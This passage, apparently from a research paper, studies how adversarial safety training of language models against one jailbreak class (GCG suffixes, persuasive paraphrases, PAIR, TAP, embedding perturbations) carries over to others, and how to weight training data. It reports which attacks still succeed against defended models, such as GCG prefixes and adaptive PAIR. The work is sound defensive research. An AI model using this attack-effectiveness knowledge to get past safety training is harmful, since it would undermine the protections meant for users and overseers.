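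Training on one attack class at a time can make a model less robust to the others. When Croce and Hein adapted a large $\ell_\infty$-robust model using only $\ell_1$ attacks, its accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ attacks fell from 65.6% to 33.9% within three passes through the training data. With E-AT's mixture of attacks, it fell only to 54.3%. A developer who adds a new class of jailbreak to training should therefore test the old classes again, and probably keep some of their examples in the training mix.

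The maximum rule is also a poor fit for a fixed budget of text examples. It needs an attack from every class on every request, so 1,000 requests and six classes require 6,000 examples, of which only 1,000 affect the model in each pass. The developer would have to optimize a suffix for every request, even where an attack that takes less compute has the higher loss. A developer who draws the class first, as E-AT does, trains on every example produced and needs only a recent success rate for each class.

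## How training on one attack changes a language model's resistance to others

The allocation rules derived earlier ignore how training on one attack class affects resistance to others. If examples of another class use less of the budget and also protect against the worst class, the best way to improve resistance to it may be to spend the whole budget on other classes.

Suppose one example of class $j$ does as much against attacks of class $k$ as $T_{jk}$ examples of class $k$ would. Then $T_{kk}$ is 1, a value of zero means no carry-over, and a negative value means that training on class $j$ weakens resistance to class $k$. The learning curve becomes

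$$p_k = a_k\, m_k^{-b}, \qquad m_k = \sum_{j} T_{jk}\, n_j .$$

One unit of money spent on class $j$ buys the equivalent of $T_{jk}/c_j$ examples of class $k$. To lower the success rate of the worst class $w$, the developer should fund the class with the highest $T_{jw}/c_j$, which may not be $w$ itself. To lower the average success rate, the developer should compare the classes by $\frac{1}{c_j}\sum_k \pi_k\, p_k T_{jk}/m_k$, which adds up the benefit to every class.

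In the earlier two-class example, where an example costs one unit in class 1 and four in class 2, the worst-class rule spends 94% of the budget on class 2 and brings both attack success rates to 13.0%. Suppose each class 1 example also improves resistance to class 2 half as much as a class 2 example does. A unit of money then buys the equivalent of half a class 2 example when spent on class 1, but only a quarter of one when spent on class 2. Spending the whole budget on class 1 lowers the success rates to 3.2% for class 1 and 8.9% for class 2, which is still the worst class.

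Experiments on language models usually produce a cruder version of this information, a matrix of attack success rates after training. Each row is a training attack, and each column is a test attack.

### The matrix for Zephyr-7B

Dékány and colleagues tested differently trained versions of Zephyr-7B, an open model with little safety training, on the same 40 harmful requests. For paraphrase training, they used requests rewritten with 40 persuasion strategies and no embedding perturbations. The suffix-trained model is R2D2, released by Mazeika and colleagues, and the embedding-trained model is a rerun of CAT. The table gives attack success in percent.

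| Training | Direct requests | Human-written | PAP | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 97.5 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 85.0 |
| Paraphrases | 17.5 | 57.5 | 2.5 | 15.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 55.0 |
| Suffixes (R2D2) | 7.5 | 45.0 | 65.0 | 7.5 | 15.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| Embedding perturbations | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 55.0 | 27.5 | 0.0 | 12.5 |

Every kind of training lowered every success rate, but by very different amounts. Paraphrase training nearly eliminated PAP, TAP and AutoDAN successes, yet GCG suffixes still worked on more than half of the requests. Suffix training was weak against paraphrase attacks instead. The paraphrase-trained model also answered direct requests more often than the other two models, probably because it never saw an undisguised request in training.

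The next table summarizes the rows and adds MixAT, which combines paraphrases with embedding perturbations. The costs are the paper's estimates for a whole training run.

| Training | Average success | Worst-class success | At-least-one success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 22.1% | 57.5% | 77.5% | $9 |
| Suffixes (R2D2) | 21.1% | 65.0% | 77.5% | $192 |
| Embedding perturbations | 17.1% | 55.0% | 67.5% | $20 |
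| MixAT | 2.5% | 12.5% | 15.0% | $11 |

The suffix-trained model had a lower average attack success rate than the paraphrase-trained model but a higher maximum, and each difference comes from only three successful attacks. Across all seven attacks, 59 of 280 attempts succeeded against the suffix-trained model and 62 against the paraphrase-trained model. In each model's worst class, where one request changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points, the counts were 26 and 23 out of 40. The two models are better described as tied on all three measures.

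MixAT's lead is far too large to be explained by variation between runs of the attacks. Across three repetitions, at least one attack succeeded against MixAT on 12.5%, 17.5% and 15% of requests. The paper's text gives this figure as 12.5% and its table gives 15%, a difference of one request.

The rows also differ in starting model and number of training updates. Mazeika and colleagues started from the base model Mistral-7B, while Dékány and colleagues adapted Zephyr, using 300 updates for paraphrases and 760 for embedding perturbations. The matrix therefore compares complete training methods that used different numbers of examples.

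### Two tests of the same suffix-trained model

Mazeika and colleagues tested R2D2 and found different weaknesses. The table compares their results on 200 standard requests with those of Dékány and colleagues.

| Attack | Mazeika: Zephyr | Mazeika: R2D2 | Dékány: Zephyr | Dékány: R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 90.5% | 0.0% | 85.0% | 0.0% |
| PAP | 31.1% | 20.7% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Human-written | 83.4% | 5.2% | 100.0% | 45.0% |
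| PAIR | 70.0% | 57.5% | 97.5% | 7.5% |
| TAP | 83.0% | 76.5% | 85.0% | 15.0% |

Both groups found that suffix training stopped GCG on these requests, but the main remaining weaknesses were PAIR and TAP in the first test and PAP in the second. Mazeika and colleagues concluded from their results that training may need to include several diverse attacks.

Different ways of counting probably explain much of the gap for PAP. Mazeika and colleagues report the share of all test prompts that succeed, and PAP produces several prompts per request. Dékány and colleagues used ten persuasion strategies per request and seem to have counted an attack on a request as successful if any of them worked, which would also explain the high rate for undefended Zephyr.

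Counting can't explain the gap for PAIR and TAP, but the choice of requests can produce one just as large. When Dékány and colleagues switched to 40 harmful requests from XSTest, a refusal test set, PAIR's success rate against R2D2 rose from 7.5% to 87.5%. At least one of four attacks (direct requests, PAP, PAIR and TAP) succeeded on 95% of these requests against R2D2, compared with 15% against a paraphrase-trained model. The test left out GCG, the attack class where suffix training does best.

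R2D2's resistance to GCG itself carried over only partly from one kind of request to another. Mazeika and colleagues found that GCG still succeeded against R2D2 21% of the time on requests that came with a passage of background text.

### Perturbations on top of paraphrases

MixAT perturbs the embeddings of its paraphrases. Let $\mathcal{R}(x)$ be the set of paraphrases of request $x$, and let $\mathcal{B}(x,\epsilon)$ contain every version of $x$ whose embeddings have moved by at most $\epsilon$. MixAT searches

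$$\mathcal{R}(x)+\mathcal{B}(0,\epsilon),$$

which contains every paraphrase together with its surroundings. The simpler alternative, DualAT, searches $\mathcal{R}(x)\cup\mathcal{B}(x,\epsilon)$. It trains on an unperturbed paraphrase in some batches and on a perturbed plain request in others. The two methods correspond to the image attackers in Tramèr and Boneh's experiments, who either combined two kinds of change or picked one.

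In MixAT, the mixing share $\alpha$ is the probability that a batch uses paraphrases. The remaining batches perturb plain requests. Dékány and colleagues varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 100% on Zephyr-7B. The table shows some of the resulting attack success rates, in percent.

| Share of paraphrases | MixAT: at least one | DualAT: at least one | DualAT: PAIR | DualAT: GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.0 | 75.0 | 25.0 | 12.5 |
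| 10% | 22.5 | 47.5 | 35.0 | 15.0 |
| 30% | 10.0 | 65.0 | 50.0 | 22.5 |
| 50% | 15.0 | 22.5 | 15.0 | 10.0 |
| 70% | 20.0 | 15.0 | 7.5 | 15.0 |
| 90% | 7.5 | 32.5 | 0.0 | 30.0 |
| 100% | 12.5 | 77.5 | 15.0 | 55.0 |

At the default share of 50%, MixAT's advantage over DualAT is only three requests. Results across all nine shares from 10 to 90% give stronger evidence. MixAT did better at eight of the nine, and its at-least-one success averaged 13.9%, compared with 37.8% for DualAT.

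The first few paraphrases helped most. With MixAT, using paraphrases in 10% of updates (about 30 of 300) instead of none cut PAP's success rate from 47.5% to 12.5%, and the share of prompts on which at least one attack succeeded from 75% to 22.5%. Beyond 30%, the results vary without a clear trend. The best result was 5%, with paraphrases in 60% of updates, but each setting had only one training run.

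At high shares of paraphrased requests, models trained with DualAT became less resistant to suffixes as they became more resistant to PAIR. MixAT did not have this trade-off, since a perturbed paraphrase trains the model against both kinds of attack at once. Including some plain requests in training still seems useful, because when MixAT used none, direct requests succeeded 7.5% of the time and human-written templates succeeded 10% of the time.

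MixAT also gives a practical case where the best attack class to fund differs from the one the model resists least. After paraphrase training, human-written templates and suffixes were the two most successful classes, at 57.5% and 55%. Adding embedding perturbations and some plain requests to the training reduced these rates to 5% and 12.5%, for about two dollars more. A developer who always funded the most successful class would have bought templates or suffixes instead.

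Adversarial training carries over better to other attacks when the examples are generated against the current model during training than when they are all generated beforehand. When Dékány and colleagues generated every example against the original model before training, the rate at which at least one attack succeeded rose from 15% to 25% on Zephyr-7B and from 25% to 55% on Llama-3-8B. PAIR's success rate on Llama-3-8B rose from 2.5% to 30%.

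### Adding a few suffixes

GCG remained MixAT's main weakness, so Dékány and colleagues also trained a version on a mix of 10% GCG suffix examples, 45% paraphrases and 45% plain requests. They perturbed the embeddings of all three. To save compute, they ran GCG for 100 steps in training instead of the 500 they used in testing.

| Model | GCG success | At-least-one success | Harmless XSTest requests accepted | Cost |
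|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 12.5% → 2.5% | 15.0% → 7.5% | 74.0% → 56.4% | $11 → $80 |
| Llama-3-8B | 22.5% → 2.5% | 25.0% → 15.0% | 40.0% → 47.6% | $8 → $64 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.0% → 2.5% | 15.0% → 5.0% | 40.4% → 46.8% | $30 → $243 |

Across all three models combined, the number of requests for which at least one attack succeeded fell from 22 to 11 out of 120. The reduction is probably real, since it appeared in each model, but training cost about eight times as much.

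The suffixes' effect on over-refusal is less clear, since acceptance of harmless requests fell only on Zephyr-7B. Three ordinary MixAT runs on that model, identical except for the random seed, had acceptance rates of 62.8%, 74.0% and 88.4%. The version with suffixes had a lower rate than all three, but chance could account for much of the drop from 74%.

For the extra $70 on Zephyr-7B, a developer could instead run ordinary MixAT six more times with different seeds or mixing shares and keep the best model. In the single run with 60% paraphrases and no suffixes, GCG succeeded on 2.5% of requests and at least one attack succeeded on 5%. These results were as good as those of the version with suffixes, but the model accepted only 45.6% of harmless requests. Choosing among runs this way requires testing held-out attacks on more than 40 requests, because the best of several noisy results will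 look better than it is.

### The pattern across models

Dékány and colleagues repeated the main comparison on five other models. The table shows the results for two attack classes after each kind of training, again in percent.

| Model | GCG: none | GCG: paraphrases | GCG: embeddings | PAIR: none | PAIR: paraphrases | PAIR: embeddings | MixAT: at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 85.0 | 55.0 | 12.5 | 97.5 | 15.0 | 55.0 | 15.0 |
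| Mistral-7B | 80.0 | 50.0 | 37.5 | 95.0 | 65.0 | 80.0 | 52.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 47.5 | 52.5 | 7.5 | 67.5 | 22.5 | 70.0 | 25.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 55.0 | 20.0 | 77.5 | 22.5 | 75.0 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0 | 67.5 | 5.0 | 82.5 | 50.0 | 72.5 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70.0 | 80.0 | 12.5 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 65.0 | 7.5 |

Embedding training cut GCG's success rate by more than half on every model, while paraphrase training made little difference to GCG on four of the six. Paraphrase training worked better than embedding training against PAIR on every model except Qwen2.5-32B. But PAIR's results are noisy. Three runs against the same embedding-trained Zephyr-7B gave success rates of 42.5%, 17.5% and 5%.

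A developer shouldn't reuse a matrix measured on another model, because training can affect each model differently. On Qwen2.5-32B, paraphrase training lowered PAP's success rate only from 60% to 35% and raised AutoDAN's from 17.5% to 55%. On Mistral-7B, MixAT left GCG's success rate at 40%, and at least one attack still broke more than half of the requests.

### The same attack in a different position

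Resistance can fail to carry over even between attacks that most classifications would put in the same class. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) turned language models of up to 11.6 billion parameters into classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam, then trained them against ten-token GCG suffixes. An attack succeeds if it makes the model change a correct label to a wrong one.

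In each round, they attacked the current model to produce 200 new examples, added these to a pool and trained on 1,000 examples from the pool and the clean data. They then changed the attack in several ways:

- Against BEAST, a weaker attack that also appends a suffix, models of every size became more robust.
- When GCG inserted its tokens 90% of the way through the text, the larger models kept most of their robustness. The smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving, depending on the task.
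- When GCG put its tokens at the start, no model size reliably kept its robustness. This test used only one random seed because it was expensive to run.

The last two tests use the same search method and differ only in the position of the tokens. A developer who counts all GCG attacks as one class could therefore spend that class's whole budget on suffixes and leave the model open to prefixes. Dividing the budget between positions would be a simple precaution, although searching for prefixes takes more compute because each change to a prefix means recomputing the text after it.

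Howe and colleagues also trained models on suffixes of random tokens. This lowered GCG's success rate from above 95% to below 75% on small models but helped larger ones much less. They suspect that small models benefit just from learning that odd suffixes can appear, while large models need stronger examples. The relative value of each class of example may therefore depend on the model's size. All this evidence on position and size comes from classifiers, which choose between labels and don't have to refuse requests.

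### A case where one class was enough

Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, found much stronger carry-over after training on only 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. For the harmful prompts, the target answers were refusals in the model's own style. Their method leaves the language model's parameters unchanged. It selects 20% of the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, and learns when to strengthen or weaken each one's output.

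The 15 harmful training prompts came from either a single attack class or a mixture of three. The tests covered five models and nine attacks, with 235 prompts per attack. The table averages over the models and counts any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack.

| Harmful training prompts | Direct requests | Human-written | GCG | PAIR | All nine attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 42.8% | 30.5% | 51.1% | 28.8% |
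| Direct requests only | 0.7% | 5.6% | 4.4% | 6.2% | 3.6% |
| Human-written only | 0.2% | 1.1% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| GCG only | 0.9% | 6.3% | 1.9% | 7.7% | 2.8% |

Training on a mixture of all three classes left an attack success rate of 3.4% over the nine attacks, so mixing them brought no gain. Training on human-written jailbreaks alone gave the lowest rates in every column except GCG. Over-refusal stayed low. The models refused 8.6% of harmless XSTest requests before training and between 10% and 11.5% afterwards, whichever prompts they had trained on.

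However, this test was easier than the one for MixAT. Judging by the rates for undefended models, the GCG and PAIR prompts in this table were probably made against those models and then reused. When Obidov and colleagues ran both attacks afresh against models trained only on direct requests, GCG's average success rate rose from 4.4% to 11.1% and PAIR's from 6.2% to 18.5%. On DeepSeek-7B, GCG's rose from 7.2% to 28.5%. The models kept much of their resistance to the other attacks, but attacks adapted to the trained model succeeded, on average, about two and a half to three times as often as those in the table.

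### Why the results differ

Adaptive attacks explain only part of the disagreement, and the choice of test attacks also matters. Six of the nine attacks in the *AttentionSwitch* test use gradients to search for token strings, so its average mostly measures how well resistance carries over to one broad class. None of the nine is a persuasive paraphrase, the class that suffix training failed to cover in the Zephyr-7B matrix.

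The starting models also differed. Undefended Zephyr-7B answered 85% of direct requests, while the five models in *AttentionSwitch* answered about 10% on average. If a model already refuses most harmful requests, training may only need to strengthen those refusals, and examples from any attack class might do that. A model that first has to learn to refuse may tie its refusals to features of the attack it trains on. This can't be the whole explanation, since Llama-3-8B refused three quarters of direct requests before training, and paraphrase training still didn't make it more resistant to GCG.

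*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) examines how fine-tuning changes a model's response to safe, unsafe and jailbreak prompts. Across several fine-tuning methods, the stronger a jailbreak was, the more the parameter changes affected it in the same way as a safe prompt. This suggests that training on plain harmful requests can fail to protect against a jailbreak because the model processes the jailbreak like a harmless request.

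Hu and colleagues' explanation fits MixAT best. They attribute error both to the limited variety of training requests and to failing to find the strongest attack near each request. Embedding perturbations mainly help find strong attacks, and paraphrases mainly add variety. Training on both should therefore make a model resist both suffixes and rewritten requests, as MixAT does on most models.

Another test by Dékány and colleagues supports this explanation. They tried suffixes built for three other versions of Zephyr-7B on a paraphrase-trained version. These succeeded on 12.5% to 30% of requests, about as often as direct requests did (25%). Suffixes built for the paraphrase-trained model succeeded on 47.5%. The weakness that remained after paraphrase training was therefore largely specific to that model, and a search around each training example can find weaknesses of this kind.

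### Measuring carry-over before buying

The Zephyr-7B matrix shows what happens when a model trains on one attack class alone. A developer who wants to use carry-over in allocation needs a somewhat different matrix, which shows what each class adds to the existing mix. In the mixing experiment, training on paraphrases alone left at-least-one success at 77.5%, and training on embedding perturbations alone left it at 75%. Judged by those two results, neither class looks worth including, but training on both lowered at-least-one success to 15%.

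The more useful experiment starts from the current mix, increases the budget for one class at a time by the same amount, and tests each resulting model against every class. Six classes require seven training runs, including one with no increase. Testing may take more compute than training. Dékány and colleagues estimate that running GCG on 240 requests takes six days on one A100, so 40 requests take about 24 hours. A MixAT run on Zephyr-7B takes four hours on two A100s, a third as much computing time. The developer could save compute by testing all seven models with the less compute-intensive attacks first and running GCG only on the few models whose increases look promising, as long as at least one of those increases is likely to help against suffixes.

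## Reweighting experiments on language models

The evidence on weighting so far has come mostly from image classifiers and small text models. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 weighted or reordered language models' safety training data. They differ in what they weight and in whether they test the trained model with jailbreaks.

### Weighting the hardest examples in each batch

WARDEN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, can be added to CAT, CAPO or MixAT. It changes only the weighting, using a version of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) formula derived earlier:

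$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\mathbb{E}\big[\exp\!\big(\ell/(\lambda+\kappa)\big)\big]\Big\}.$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ now runs over the current batch, and the added constant $\kappa$ keeps the formula stable when $\lambda$ approaches zero. With a radius $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 and negligible $\kappa$, the three earlier example losses (0.2, 0.5 and 1.5) get weights of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.55.

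Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda$ in two ways. In the learned version, $\lambda$ starts at 5 and is trained by gradient descent along with the model. In the solved version, the trainer finds the best $\lambda$ for each batch. The derivative of the objective with respect to $\lambda$ equals $\varepsilon$ minus the KL divergence of the weights from uniform. Solving for $\lambda$ therefore makes the weights as uneven as the radius $\varepsilon$ allows, unless $\kappa$ already keeps them closer to uniform.

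The tests used 40 harmful requests and four attacks: direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. The table compares the retrained original methods with both versions of WARDEN. Each cell gives the percentage for the original method, learned $\lambda$ and solved $\lambda$, in that order.

| Model and method | Average attack success | Worst of four attacks | Harmless queries answered |
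|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.1 / 38.6 / 20.6 | 67.5 / 55.0 / 32.5 | 97.5 / 95.0 / 95.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6 / 19.8 / 12.1 | 30.0 / 24.0 / 17.5 | 97.5 / 55.0 / 47.5 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10.0 / 5.6 / 5.8 | 32.5 / 17.5 / 17.5 | 100 / 95.0 / 95.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 7.5 / 3.9 / 6.3 | 22.5 / 12.5 / 20.0 | 90.0 / 100 / 97.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 10.6 / 7.8 / 6.5 | 32.5 / 22.5 / 20.0 | 97.5 / 97.5 / 97.5 |
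| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 6.3 / 0.0 / 4.5 | 22.5 / 0.0 / 17.5 | 100 / 65.0 / 100 |

Both versions lowered the average and the maximum in every row, so these results give no reason to prefer one objective over the other. The largest improvement was on Mistral-7B with CAPO, where solving for $\lambda$ cut successful direct requests from 27 of 40 to 13. CAPO alone already stopped every attack on Llama-2-7B, and MixAT left little room for improvement. On Llama-3-8B, the learned version reduced successful GCG attacks on the MixAT model from five to two.

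The average attack success rate can fall even as one class of attack becomes more successful. On Zephyr-7B with CAPO, learning $\lambda$ lowered the average by three points, but the success rate of human-written jailbreaks rose from 13% to 24%. The model also began refusing almost half of the harmless queries. Solving for $\lambda$ brought all four attack success rates below CAPO's, but the model then answered only 19 of 40 harmless queries. Both models refuse too many harmless queries to meet any reasonable cap on over-refusal.

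CAPO trains without ordinary conversations, which may explain why heavier weighting on harmful requests did so much damage on Zephyr. But CAT does train on them, and its learned version still answered only 65% of harmless queries on Llama-3-8B. On Llama-2-7B, WARDEN instead raised CAPO's compliance from 85% to 97.5%. A developer would have to measure the effect on each model.

#### How much weighting helps

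Zhang and colleagues varied the radius on Mistral-7B, using CAPO and solving for $\lambda$. Average attack success was lowest near a radius of 0.1 and rose at larger values, while scores on harmless tasks changed little. They attribute the rise to a large radius concentrating training on too few examples. In the main experiments, the best radius ranged from 0.05 to 0.8 depending on the model and method.

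A radius of 0.1 is a mild setting. Dropping the easiest 10% of a batch and weighting the rest equally gives a divergence of 0.105 from equal weights over the whole batch.

The choice of $\lambda$ appeared to matter even more. On the same model, average attack success was 53.6% with $\lambda$ fixed at 5, 36.9% with a learned $\lambda$ that started at 5, and 20.6% with a solved $\lambda$. The fixed version was worse than CAPO with no reweighting, which averaged 44.1%.

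The gap between the fixed and learned versions is hard to explain by the weights alone. The learned version used a step size of 0.001, so $\lambda$ probably stayed close to 5 over a few hundred updates. Both versions would then have weighted the examples nearly the same way, yet their results differ by almost 17 points. Some of that gap may come from variation between training runs, and Zhang and colleagues give only one result for each version.

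Their tests of CAT on Llama-3-8B support the same conclusion. GCG succeeded on 2.5% of requests against the released CAT model and on 22.5% against the one they retrained. The released model's average attack success rate, 1.25%, is also lower than the 4.5% for solved $\lambda$. So most of WARDEN's gains on CAT are no larger than the difference between two models trained with the same method. The gains from solved $\lambda$ with CAPO on Mistral are larger and appear across all four attacks, so they are less likely to be noise. With learned $\lambda$, AutoDAN's success rate on that model rose slightly, from 25% to 27.5%.

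#### What the weights could reach

The four attacks leave out persuasive paraphrases, PAIR and TAP, the three most successful attacks on the embedding-trained Zephyr-7B in tests by Dékány and colleagues. WARDEN's worst-class figures are therefore the maximum over attacks that such training already handles comparatively well.

WARDEN also couldn't shift weight between attack classes in these experiments. CAT and CAPO train on a single class, plain requests with perturbed embeddings. MixAT trains on both paraphrased and plain requests, but each batch contains only one kind, and WARDEN compares examples only within a batch. The lower success of GCG or AutoDAN came from reweighting requests, which built resistance that carried over to attacks outside the training data.

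Weighting within batches also limits how much a hard example can count, because the weights in each batch sum to one. A batch of eight easy examples gets as much total weight as a batch of eight hard ones, and an example can count for at most eight times its usual share, however high its loss. A developer who wants to emphasize a rare class would need to weight across the whole dataset or make sure the class appears in most batches.

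### Groups that later training erases

Chen and colleagues applied group DRO to a different threat. A company trains a model to refuse harmful requests, then lets customers fine-tune it on their own data. This fine-tuning can weaken the refusals, even if the customer's data are harmless.

Their method, Vulnerability-Aware Alignment (VAA), first identifies which safety examples the model tends to forget. They fine-tuned a safety-trained model on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, with 10% harmful examples mixed in, and repeatedly tested it on the original safety prompts during fine-tuning. They put an example in the vulnerable group if the model ever gave a harmful answer to it after earlier answering it safely, and in the other group otherwise.

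The forgotten examples overlapped substantially across fine-tuning tasks and across different shares of harmful data. This overlap makes the grouping usable, because the company can't know what data a future customer will use.

The safety training then starts again with the two groups. Each step does the following:

1. Draw one group according to the current probabilities, and take a batch from it.
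2. Compute the gradient of the loss and shift the model's parameters a small distance in the direction that increases it.
3. Combine the losses before and after the shift. The second loss counts for nothing at the start of training and for everything at the end.
4. Divide the result by the group's probability and use it to raise that probability, as in the EXP3 version of group DRO.
5. Undo the shift and update the model to lower the combined loss.

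The parameter shift imitates the damage that later fine-tuning might do. It is unrelated to the embedding perturbations in CAT, which change the input.

Chen and colleagues trained Llama 7B on 2,000 safety examples and then fine-tuned it on four tasks, with 10% harmful data in each. The harmful score is the share of answers to unseen malicious instructions that a moderation model classifies as harmful. It averaged 34.5% after ordinary safety training, 31.3% with the best competing method and 24.8% with VAA. When the fine-tuning data were entirely harmless, VAA lowered the score from 23.1% to 12.4% on SST-2, a task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

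They also changed the groups and the sampling rule one at a time, using SST-2 with 10% harmful data.

| Safety training | Harmful score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 32.9% |
| VAA without groups | 26.4% |
| Fixed probabilities, higher for the smaller group | 28.6% |
| Vulnerable group only | 29.3% |
| Other group only | 34.0% |
| VAA with 10% of examples swapped between groups | 21.1% |
| VAA | 20.0% |

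Removing the groups left about half of the improvement, which presumably came from the parameter shifts. The other half depended on adjusting the groups' probabilities during training. Fixed probabilities based on group size did no better than having no groups. Swapping a tenth of the examples between groups had little effect, so a developer may not need perfect labels.

The groups Chen and colleagues had found using Llama also helped when they trained Qwen2.5-7B. After five passes of later fine-tuning, its harmful score was 22.1%, compared with 33.1% for ordinary training. Reusing groups avoids repeating the trial fine-tuning. VAA's training needs about 1.5 times as many gradient computations as ordinary training.

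These are the clearest gains from group DRO in language-model safety training, but none of the tests used a jailbreak. The groups depend on which examples the model forgets during later fine-tuning, and an example it remembers may still be easy to attack with a disguised prompt.

### Constraints as weights on harm categories

Another approach sets a target for each group instead of minimizing the worst group's loss. Let $C_k(\theta)$ be the rate of unsafe answers in harm category $k$, and let $F(\theta)$ be a loss that measures unhelpfulness. The developer minimizes $F$ subject to $C_k \le t$ for every category. The usual way to handle such constraints is to add them to the loss with multipliers $\mu_k \ge 0$:

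$$F(\theta)+\sum_k \mu_k\,\big(C_k(\theta)-t\big).$$

The multiplier $\mu_k$ acts as a weight on category $k$ when the model is trained. After each round of training, it changes in proportion to $C_k - t$ but never falls below zero. With a target of $t = 5\%$, a category with $C_k = 12\%$ gains weight and one with $C_k = 2\%$ loses it.

Group DRO solves a closely related problem, in which the developer drops $F$ and minimizes the target $t$ instead. Setting the derivative with respect to $t$ to zero then forces the multipliers to sum to one. With a fixed target they have no fixed sum, so all of them can fall to zero once every category is safe enough, leaving the model free to improve its helpfulness. But if a category can't reach the target, its multiplier keeps growing and can eventually overwhelm $F$, whereas a group DRO weight can't exceed one.

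*Cat-DPO* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains on pairs of answers. In safety training, each pair has a safe answer and an unsafe one. DPO uses the same quantity $h$ as CAPO, but without an attack. This quantity measures how far training has shifted the model towards the safe answer. The DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.

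Cat-DPO gives each harm category its own safety margin, which tightens while the model still produces unsafe answers in that category and relaxes as it improves. A simple loss with a margin $m_k$ shows why this works like a weight:

$$-\log\sigma(\beta h-m_k).$$

The push towards the safe answer is proportional to $\sigma(m_k-\beta h)$. At $\beta h = 2$, this is 0.12 with no margin and 0.50 with a margin of 2, so the margin multiplies the pair's weight by about four. As $h$ grows, the ratio approaches $e^2$, or about 7.4, while both values shrink towards zero. At large $h$, a fixed margin is therefore equivalent to a fixed weight, and its effect can fade in the same way when the model fits all its training pairs. A margin that keeps rising can delay the fading, but it still affects only pairs the model has already seen.

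Earlier methods adapted a single weight or none. *BSO* (2026) describes Safe RLHF, which learns a separate model of harm and adjusts a multiplier during reinforcement learning, and DPO-style training, which adds a constant margin to pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) derives a margin for each pair from a constraint. The margin is larger when the original model gives both answers a low probability, so it depends on how difficult each pair is, not on its category.

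Yang and colleagues compared Cat-DPO with six other preference-learning methods on two models. Cat-DPO improved overall helpfulness and harmlessness, and narrowed the gap between the safest and least safe categories. The overall gain in harmlessness makes it less likely that the gap narrowed because the safest categories got worse.

Harm categories divide requests by what the user asks for, while attack classes divide them by how the user disguises the request. A model can be equally safe on questions about fraud and malware and still fail on both when the user uses a persuasive paraphrase. The same multipliers would work with attack classes if the developer measured $C_k$ with fresh attacks of each class.

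### Easy examples before hard ones

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) changed the order of the training data. They used DPO to train three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on pairs of safe and unsafe answers. Others had already removed the models' built-in refusals.

Staged-Competence scores a pair's difficulty by having the untrained model answer the prompt and measuring whether its answer is closer in meaning to the safe answer or the unsafe one. It then sorts the pairs by this score and splits them into three equal stages, from easy to hard. After each stage, the current model becomes the reference from which DPO measures change. Within a stage, the trainer samples from a pool that starts with the easiest pairs and grows to include the rest.

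The table averages their results over the three models, with three training runs of each method. The harmful requests come from three test sets that differ from the training data. Prefilling is an attack that starts the model's answer with the opening words of a harmful answer.

| Training | Harmful answers to plain requests | Prefilling success | GCG success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO, random order | 23.5% | 45.3% | 23.9% |
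| Fixed order, easy to hard | 19.3% | 40.8% | 18.9% |
| Three stages, random order within each | 19.1% | 34.9% | 19.4% |
| Growing pool, one stage | 13.9% | 33.2% | 14.6% |
| Staged-Competence | 9.9% | 22.6% | 8.8% |

The average attack success rate across these two attacks, PAIR, and two other automated searches fell from 37.4% to 20.9%. Over-refusal stayed near zero, but accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell by one to three points. The training pairs did not include a deliberately collected set of jailbreak classes, so the gains against attacks are again carry-over.

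The growing pool also changes the weights, in the opposite direction from WARDEN. The pool's size grows roughly with the square root of the time spent in the stage. If $d$ is a pair's difficulty rank within its stage, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, the trainer draws the pair about $2(1-d)$ times as often as the average pair. The easiest pairs come up about twice as often as average, and the hardest 10% about a tenth as often as average. Of the partial versions in the table, the one with the growing pool gave the largest improvement on all three tests.

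WARDEN improved robustness by emphasizing hard examples, while Kumar and colleagues improved it by drawing them less often. WARDEN measures difficulty by the current loss under attack, which changes as the model learns, but Kumar and colleagues score each pair once before training. Their hardest pairs may also include more labelling errors.

Such errors were common in the sources they used. In one popular safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, a judge classified 82% of the preferred answers as unsafe, because annotators had marked the better of two answers even when both were harmful. Kumar and colleagues kept only 10,931 of 92,840 pairs from two datasets. Weighting the raw pairs by loss could have given the most weight to preferences that teach the model to comply. *CompassDPO* (2026) addresses this problem by using each pair's margin during training to control how unreliable comparisons distort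 the updates.

Kumar and colleagues also broke the results down by harm category, although their method doesn't use categories. In categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts, the rate of harmful answers fell from 29.7% to 7.5%. In the other categories, it fell from 16.5% to 4.4%. The rate fell by many more percentage points in the rare categories, but by about three quarters in both groups. Among the clearly harmful categories, the worst rate fell from 43.5% to 18.7%.

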